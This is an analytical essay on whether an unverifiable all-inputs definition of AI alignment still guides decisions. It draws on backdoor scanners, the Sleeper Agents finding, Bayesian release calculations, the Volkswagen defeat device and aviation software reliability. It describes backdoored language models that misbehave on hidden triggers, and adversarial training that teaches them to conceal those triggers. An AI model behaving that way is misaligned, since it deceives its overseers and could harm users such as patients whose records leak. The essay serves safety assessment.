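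Pushing a model's activations away from their usual pattern might expose the hidden plans, but this is not an input in Carlsmith's sense, any more than brain surgery is. If a behaviorist counted such edits as inputs, no model would be aligned, because a large enough edit can presumably make any model produce harmful text. The behaviorist can still treat the result as a warning that further training could weaken the part of the model that blocks the plans.

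In the third case, one model might be a table that stores an answer to every possible prompt, while the other works out the same answers by reasoning. Smith and colleagues use a table like this, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, to show that a system's internals may contain no pattern for a deception detector to find. Nobody could build such a table for a language model's whole input space. The behaviorist must give both models the same verdict because they give the same answer to every prompt.

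It is unclear whether the table counts as aligned under Apollo Research's definition, because it arguably has no goals to compare with its designers' intentions. The definition's supporters also need to explain which internal differences matter. Two networks could compute XOR by different algorithms, and nobody would call one of them misaligned because of that. If a difference in goals matters more than a difference in algorithms, supporters must say what makes something a goal. When two models give the same answers to every possible input, supporters can't identify a difference in goals by a difference in how the models would act.

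## What use is a definition that cannot be verified?

Nobody can show that a language model answers acceptably on every possible input, and nobody can yet reliably identify its goals. A critic could therefore accept the all-inputs definition as correct but still call it useless, because it would change no decision if nobody can tell whether a model meets it.

Suppose a hospital must choose between two models from the same developer. They have the same kind of training records, the same test scores and the same scan results, but one has a backdoor that none of this evidence reveals. By the definition, only the model without the backdoor is aligned. The hospital still has no reason to prefer either model, so the definition doesn't help it choose.

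### Differences that make no difference

In section 271 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who can't remember what "pain" means and keeps applying the word to different things, yet uses it in a way that fits everyone else's use. He compares the faulty memory, which has no effect on anything, to "a wheel that can be turned though nothing else moves with it" and is therefore not part of the mechanism. The critic thinks the word "aligned" likewise has no effect on anything once we have all the test and scan results.

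William James made a similar point in *Pragmatism* (1907) with a story about a camping trip. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks around the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. The campers argued about whether the man goes around the squirrel. James answered that the man does if "around" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but doesn't if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. This distinction settled the argument. As a general rule, James asked what practical difference it would make if one view were true instead of the other, and called the dispute idle if there was none.

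This rule supports the critic less than it seems to. If the first of the hospital's models has the backdoor, anyone who enters the trigger can get patients' records out of it, and nothing comparable depends on the answer to the squirrel question. The critic asks what anyone can find out in advance, but James's rule is about what would follow if a claim were true. Wittgenstein's example is also different, because the faulty memory never has a visible effect and a backdoor may have one tomorrow. The critic therefore has to argue from decisions that people make before the trigger appears.

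Choosing between the two models is only one of those decisions. If you were on a plane with two parachutes and knew that one was packed wrongly, you would have no reason to prefer either, but you would have a good reason not to jump. The hospital can likewise reject both models, or use both but keep them away from patients' records. Such caution makes sense only if the hospital cares whether a model has a backdoor.

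Großmann reaches a position close to the critic's for different reasons. Instead of relying on one-time certification, Großmann wants people to monitor continuously how AI systems affect society, keep reassessing which uses need restricting, and hold those who deploy AI agents responsible for what the agents do. One worry is that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that society needs now. As an example of this attitude, Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. This differs from the complaint that an unverifiable definition has no effect. If a government made such a definition a condition of release, it would stop developers from ever releasing anything.

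Monitoring also can't reveal a hidden trigger before someone uses it. Großmann accepts that monitoring has limits and cites a proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that some models have harmful prompts which no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Großmann also warns that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. That is a good reason to distrust certificates, but also a reason to want a stricter standard than a low failure rate.

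### What training and searches aim at

A developer can use a target without being able to confirm that a model has reached it. Let ℓ(x) measure how bad a model's answer to the input x is, and let μ(x) be the probability that a prompt is x. Ordinary training tries to reduce the average,

Σ μ(x) · ℓ(x)

A trigger that appears in one prompt per billion adds only a billionth of its badness to this sum, so reducing the average gives training almost no reason to remove it. A developer who has the all-inputs definition in mind would instead try to reduce the worst case,

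max ℓ(x) over all x in X

A trigger's rarity does not affect a model's worst-case performance. In 2017, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues proposed a method for training image classifiers to improve it. A program searches for an altered image on which the classifier does badly, training adjusts the weights to improve the classifier's answer, and the two steps repeat.

Nobody can calculate how bad a language model's worst answer would be across all possible prompts, but an incomplete search still helps. The worst answer found so far gives a lower bound, and correcting it removes one known failure. The developer never learns how far there is to go. That is a serious drawback, but plenty of useful work shares it. A doctor can treat every disease a patient is known to have without being able to certify perfect health.

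The definition also lets developers describe one way such training can fail. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training could teach backdoored models to recognize their triggers more precisely. The models stopped misbehaving on the inputs the researchers had found but still misbehaved on the real trigger. A developer who judged the training only by the inputs in the search would call it a success, but under a definition that covers all inputs it failed, because the original fault remained and had become harder to find.

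Researchers rely on the same distinction when they measure how well a detector works. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the test models whose trigger was a fixed phrase, and the others count as misses only because they would misbehave when given that phrase. If "backdoored" meant only "flagged by the scanner", this scanner would have a perfect detection rate, and so would one that flagged models at random.

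The critic can correctly point out that the researchers planted these triggers themselves, so they could easily check which models were backdoored. That knowledge is what makes the definition useful outside the laboratory. Researchers measure the detection rate on models with known triggers, and a developer then applies that rate to a model that may have unknown ones.

### How a probability can change a decision

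Let p be the probability, before any examination, that a model has a backdoor. Let m be the chance that a backdoored model gets a clean result, and c the chance that a model without a backdoor does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

Suppose p is 1%, and the trigger is the one-in-a-billion string that three million ordinary tests would miss 99.7% of the time. A model without the backdoor would certainly pass. The probability of a backdoor after three million clean tests is therefore

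0.01 × 0.997 / (0.01 × 0.997 + 0.99) ≈ 0.997%

All those tests have hardly changed it. A scan with an 88% detection rate and no false alarms does much better, because only 12% of backdoored models would come out clean:

0.01 × 0.12 / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

Suppose that releasing the model would earn its developer $20 million, and that releasing it with a backdoor would also cause an average of $5 billion in damage. If the developer counts that damage as its own loss, it should release the model only if the expected damage is below $20 million.

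| Evidence about the model | Probability of a backdoor | Expected damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $50 million | Withhold |
| Three million clean tests | 0.997% | $49.9 million | Withhold |
| A clean scan | 0.12% | $6 million | Release |
| A clean scan, if the scanner can find only half of all kinds of backdoor | 0.56% | $28 million | Withhold |

The last row assumes that half of the backdoors a model might have, weighted by how likely they are, do not involve a fixed string, so the scanner misses them. This is a real concern about the Microsoft scanner. Under this assumption, the detection rate is 44%, which reverses the decision.

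If the 88% rate does apply, the scan is worth almost $14 million to this developer, who would otherwise withhold the model and earn nothing. The scan has a 99% chance of coming back clean, and releasing the model is then worth $14 million on average ($20 million minus $6 million). Nobody has verified that the model is free of backdoors, but the calculation uses a probability that the model has one, which makes sense only if there is a fact about whether it does.

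Few developers could defend an exact prior of 1%, but in this example they don't need an exact figure. Before the scan, any prior above 0.4% is a reason to withhold the model. After a clean scan, any prior below about 3.2% is low enough to release it. Two people whose priors are 0.5% and 3% should therefore make the same decisions. The calculation doesn't help people whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

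A different objection is that a backdoor causes damage only if somebody triggers it, so the developer should care about the inputs that the model will receive. The $5 billion already accounts for this, since it could be $50 billion in damage from a triggered backdoor multiplied by a 10% chance that anybody triggers it. The developer can reduce the 10% by limiting who may send prompts to the model, and the scan reduces the 1%. It helps to keep the two percentages separate because the 1% depends on the model, while the 10% depends on its users and enemies.

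### The Volkswagen defeat device

A definition can also matter after somebody finds a trigger, because it determines what the discovery shows about the product. US car emissions law contained such a definition long before anyone discovered that Volkswagen was breaking that law.

Federal regulations define a defeat device as an auxiliary emission control device that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". Exceptions include conditions that the official test substantially covers and devices that protect the vehicle against damage or accident. An auxiliary device is any part of the design that senses something such as temperature or speed in order to turn emission controls on, off, up or down. Manufacturers have to disclose these devices when they apply for the certificate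 that allows them to sell a car.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test, which takes place on rollers in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta produced 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the standard on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

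California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's further tests showed that the update had done little. The agencies said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models until they understood why. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software could detect a test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully if these matched the official test, but otherwise the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount.

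Engineers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The definition then gave the agencies a legal reason to demand an explanation, and it meant that the results on the rollers were no defense. It also applied to cars that had never been on a road. A new Jetta at a dealership already contained a defeat device, so the agencies could act before it polluted anything. Knowing what to look for also helped with other cars. Moritz Contag and colleagues later worked out the defeat device's logic from engine software and searched hundreds of other versions of the software for something similar.

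The Volkswagen example only partly supports the behaviorist. The legal definition covers normal driving rather than every possible condition, so it is closer to a definition over likely inputs. It also refers to parts of the design and their purpose, so it isn't purely behavioral. Volkswagen's software was also easier to catch than a rare trigger, because the cars behaved badly almost everywhere except in the test, and anybody who measured one on a motorway could have noticed. More realistic tests would not expose a trigger as rare as "Quartz ledger:".

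### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has long used safety targets that nobody can confirm by testing. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ flight hours. Two 1993 papers explain why this troubles engineers when the system depends on software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit fails on average about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so someone testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

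Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the process enough, because each bug is rarer than the one before and takes longer to appear. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the improvement continued at the same rate, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

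Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayes' theorem to show how little a clean record establishes. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we began with no opinion about its reliability, then the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours, we would need to have seen a billion already. A short test can support a much stronger conclusion only if we already had strong reasons to trust the program. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and then expects a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in the million hours from the start.

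Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless denied that such targets are meaningless. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years of flying. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, this is a reasonable requirement for one of them. The target comes from the number of crashes people are willing to accept, which doesn't depend on how difficult testing is.

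The comparison with AI models is closer if the target is no failures at all. Butler and Finelli remark that software doesn't wear out, so it is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification" from the start. Failures look random only because the environment's inputs are unpredictable. Correctness is a yes-or-no property, like alignment over all inputs, and some engineers think this explains how regulators can reasonably approve an airliner.

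Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the fact that much of the work of approving flight software consists of checking requirements, designs and code. Assessors don't expect to find faults at that stage, and would doubt the whole development process if they did. The purpose, on this account, is to become more confident that there are none. Let q be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and let r be its chance of failing on any one flight if it does have some. The probability that it survives n flights without failing is then

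q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the total never falls below q. If q is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never fails, even if it controls every aircraft of its type for decades.

A limit on the failure rate doesn't provide this kind of assurance. Suppose a developer knows only that a model fails on fewer than one prompt in a million. If the model receives a billion prompts a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. But if the probability of a backdoor is 0.12%, there is at least a 99.88% chance that no backdoor will ever cause a failure, however many prompts people send. This answers Großmann's concern about scale better than a low failure rate could. The strict definition therefore has a use that more tolerant definitions lack, and assessors can apply it by estimating the probability that a model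 meets it.

Rushby and colleagues put this forward as a theory to test. They proposed asking regulators to imagine 100 systems that had met a set of requirements and to estimate how many would ever fail because of a fault that those requirements should have excluded. They also recognized that the public would want some protection in case the software had faults. A few thousand test flights may justify six months of service with a small fleet, but not decades of service. Six months without a failure can then justify the next period with a larger fleet.

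AI developers could release a model in stages in the same way, and this would probably expose a trigger such as fishing trips, which ordinary users often mention. Staged release would work less well against an attacker. The reasoning about flights assumes that a dangerous fault is equally likely to appear on every flight, but someone who knows a secret string can wait to use it until the model has passed every stage.

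Engineers disagree about whether their use of such targets is sound. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that they had once paraphrased the aviation software standard of the time as requiring a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could prove that a system had achieved it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admitted that some people had called this a caricature, but they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. They also complained that others were citing their own arguments to defend the existing approach.

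The targets had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, a hundredth of the figure for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, said that expensive analyses supporting such claims are often wrong. Aviation's example therefore shows that people can set a target they can't test and use it to make decisions, but not that they are entitled to say they have met it.

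In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described more honest options. People can use the system while admitting that their confidence is limited, refuse to use it, or start with a less demanding target and openly defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk. All three require them to keep the target separate from the evidence they have collected. A company that redefined "aligned" as "passed our tests" could no longer report how far its evidence falls short of the target.

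### Low risk without proof of alignment

Decisions to release AI models have so far relied much less on such reasoning than the aviation example might suggest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It treats pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment, which would include a hidden trigger. It argues that unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely to exist, and that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low, which is a claim about both damage and probability. It also lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

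METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

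The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

Their judgment is the best evidence for the charge that the definition is idle, because they would have reached much the same judgment whether or not the models were aligned. The developer in the earlier example would be in a similar position if its model could do less damage. With a 1% chance of a backdoor and $20 million to gain, it should release the model without a scan as long as a backdoor would cause less than $2 billion in damage. If the model could do at most $500 million in damage, the expected loss would be $5 million, and even a 3% chance of a backdoor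 would not change the decision.

This way of avoiding the question works only while capabilities remain limited. If the possible damage rises to $50 billion, the developer needs the probability of a backdoor to be below 0.04%, so a clean scan that leaves it at 0.12% is no longer enough. The developer must then find better evidence about untested inputs or limit what the model can do. To see how much of the reassurance came from the models' weakness, Jurkovic and colleagues had to ask whether the evidence ruled out misalignment. A reviewer who equated good test results with alignment could also have concluded that the risk was low, but that reasoning would still seem to apply to a much more capable model.

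### Where the charge survives

The definition is useless to a developer who applies it literally and allows no exceptions. Almost every language model probably has some jailbreak, so the probability that a given model fails on at least one input is close to 100% before anyone examines it. No scan will change that figure much, so it can't help the developer decide whether to release the model. The calculations above avoid this problem because they concern backdoors, a narrower kind of failure. They would also work for a requirement that a model never seriously harm a user who made an innocent request, as long as some models had a reasonable chance of meeting it.

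Even that requirement may be too strict for agents, because web pages can contain hidden instructions. If every available agent sometimes follows them, a company can't choose between agents by checking whether they ever do. It would do better to compare how easily attackers can exploit each agent and how much damage they could do. Developers can still use the strict requirement as the target for worst-case training.

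The charge also holds when every practical examination gives the same result whether or not there is a backdoor. In the formula above, m and c are then equal, so the probability of a backdoor stays unchanged. This is true of the random-feature classifiers that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. A bank that initially sees a 1% chance of a backdoor in such a classifier will still see a 1% chance after any efficient test or inspection of the weights. The bank can change the odds only by controlling how the model is made, for instance by choosing a supplier it trusts more.

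None of this helps the hospital with its original choice between the two models, because all the evidence about them is the same. If it decides to use one of them anyway, it will have to pick at random.
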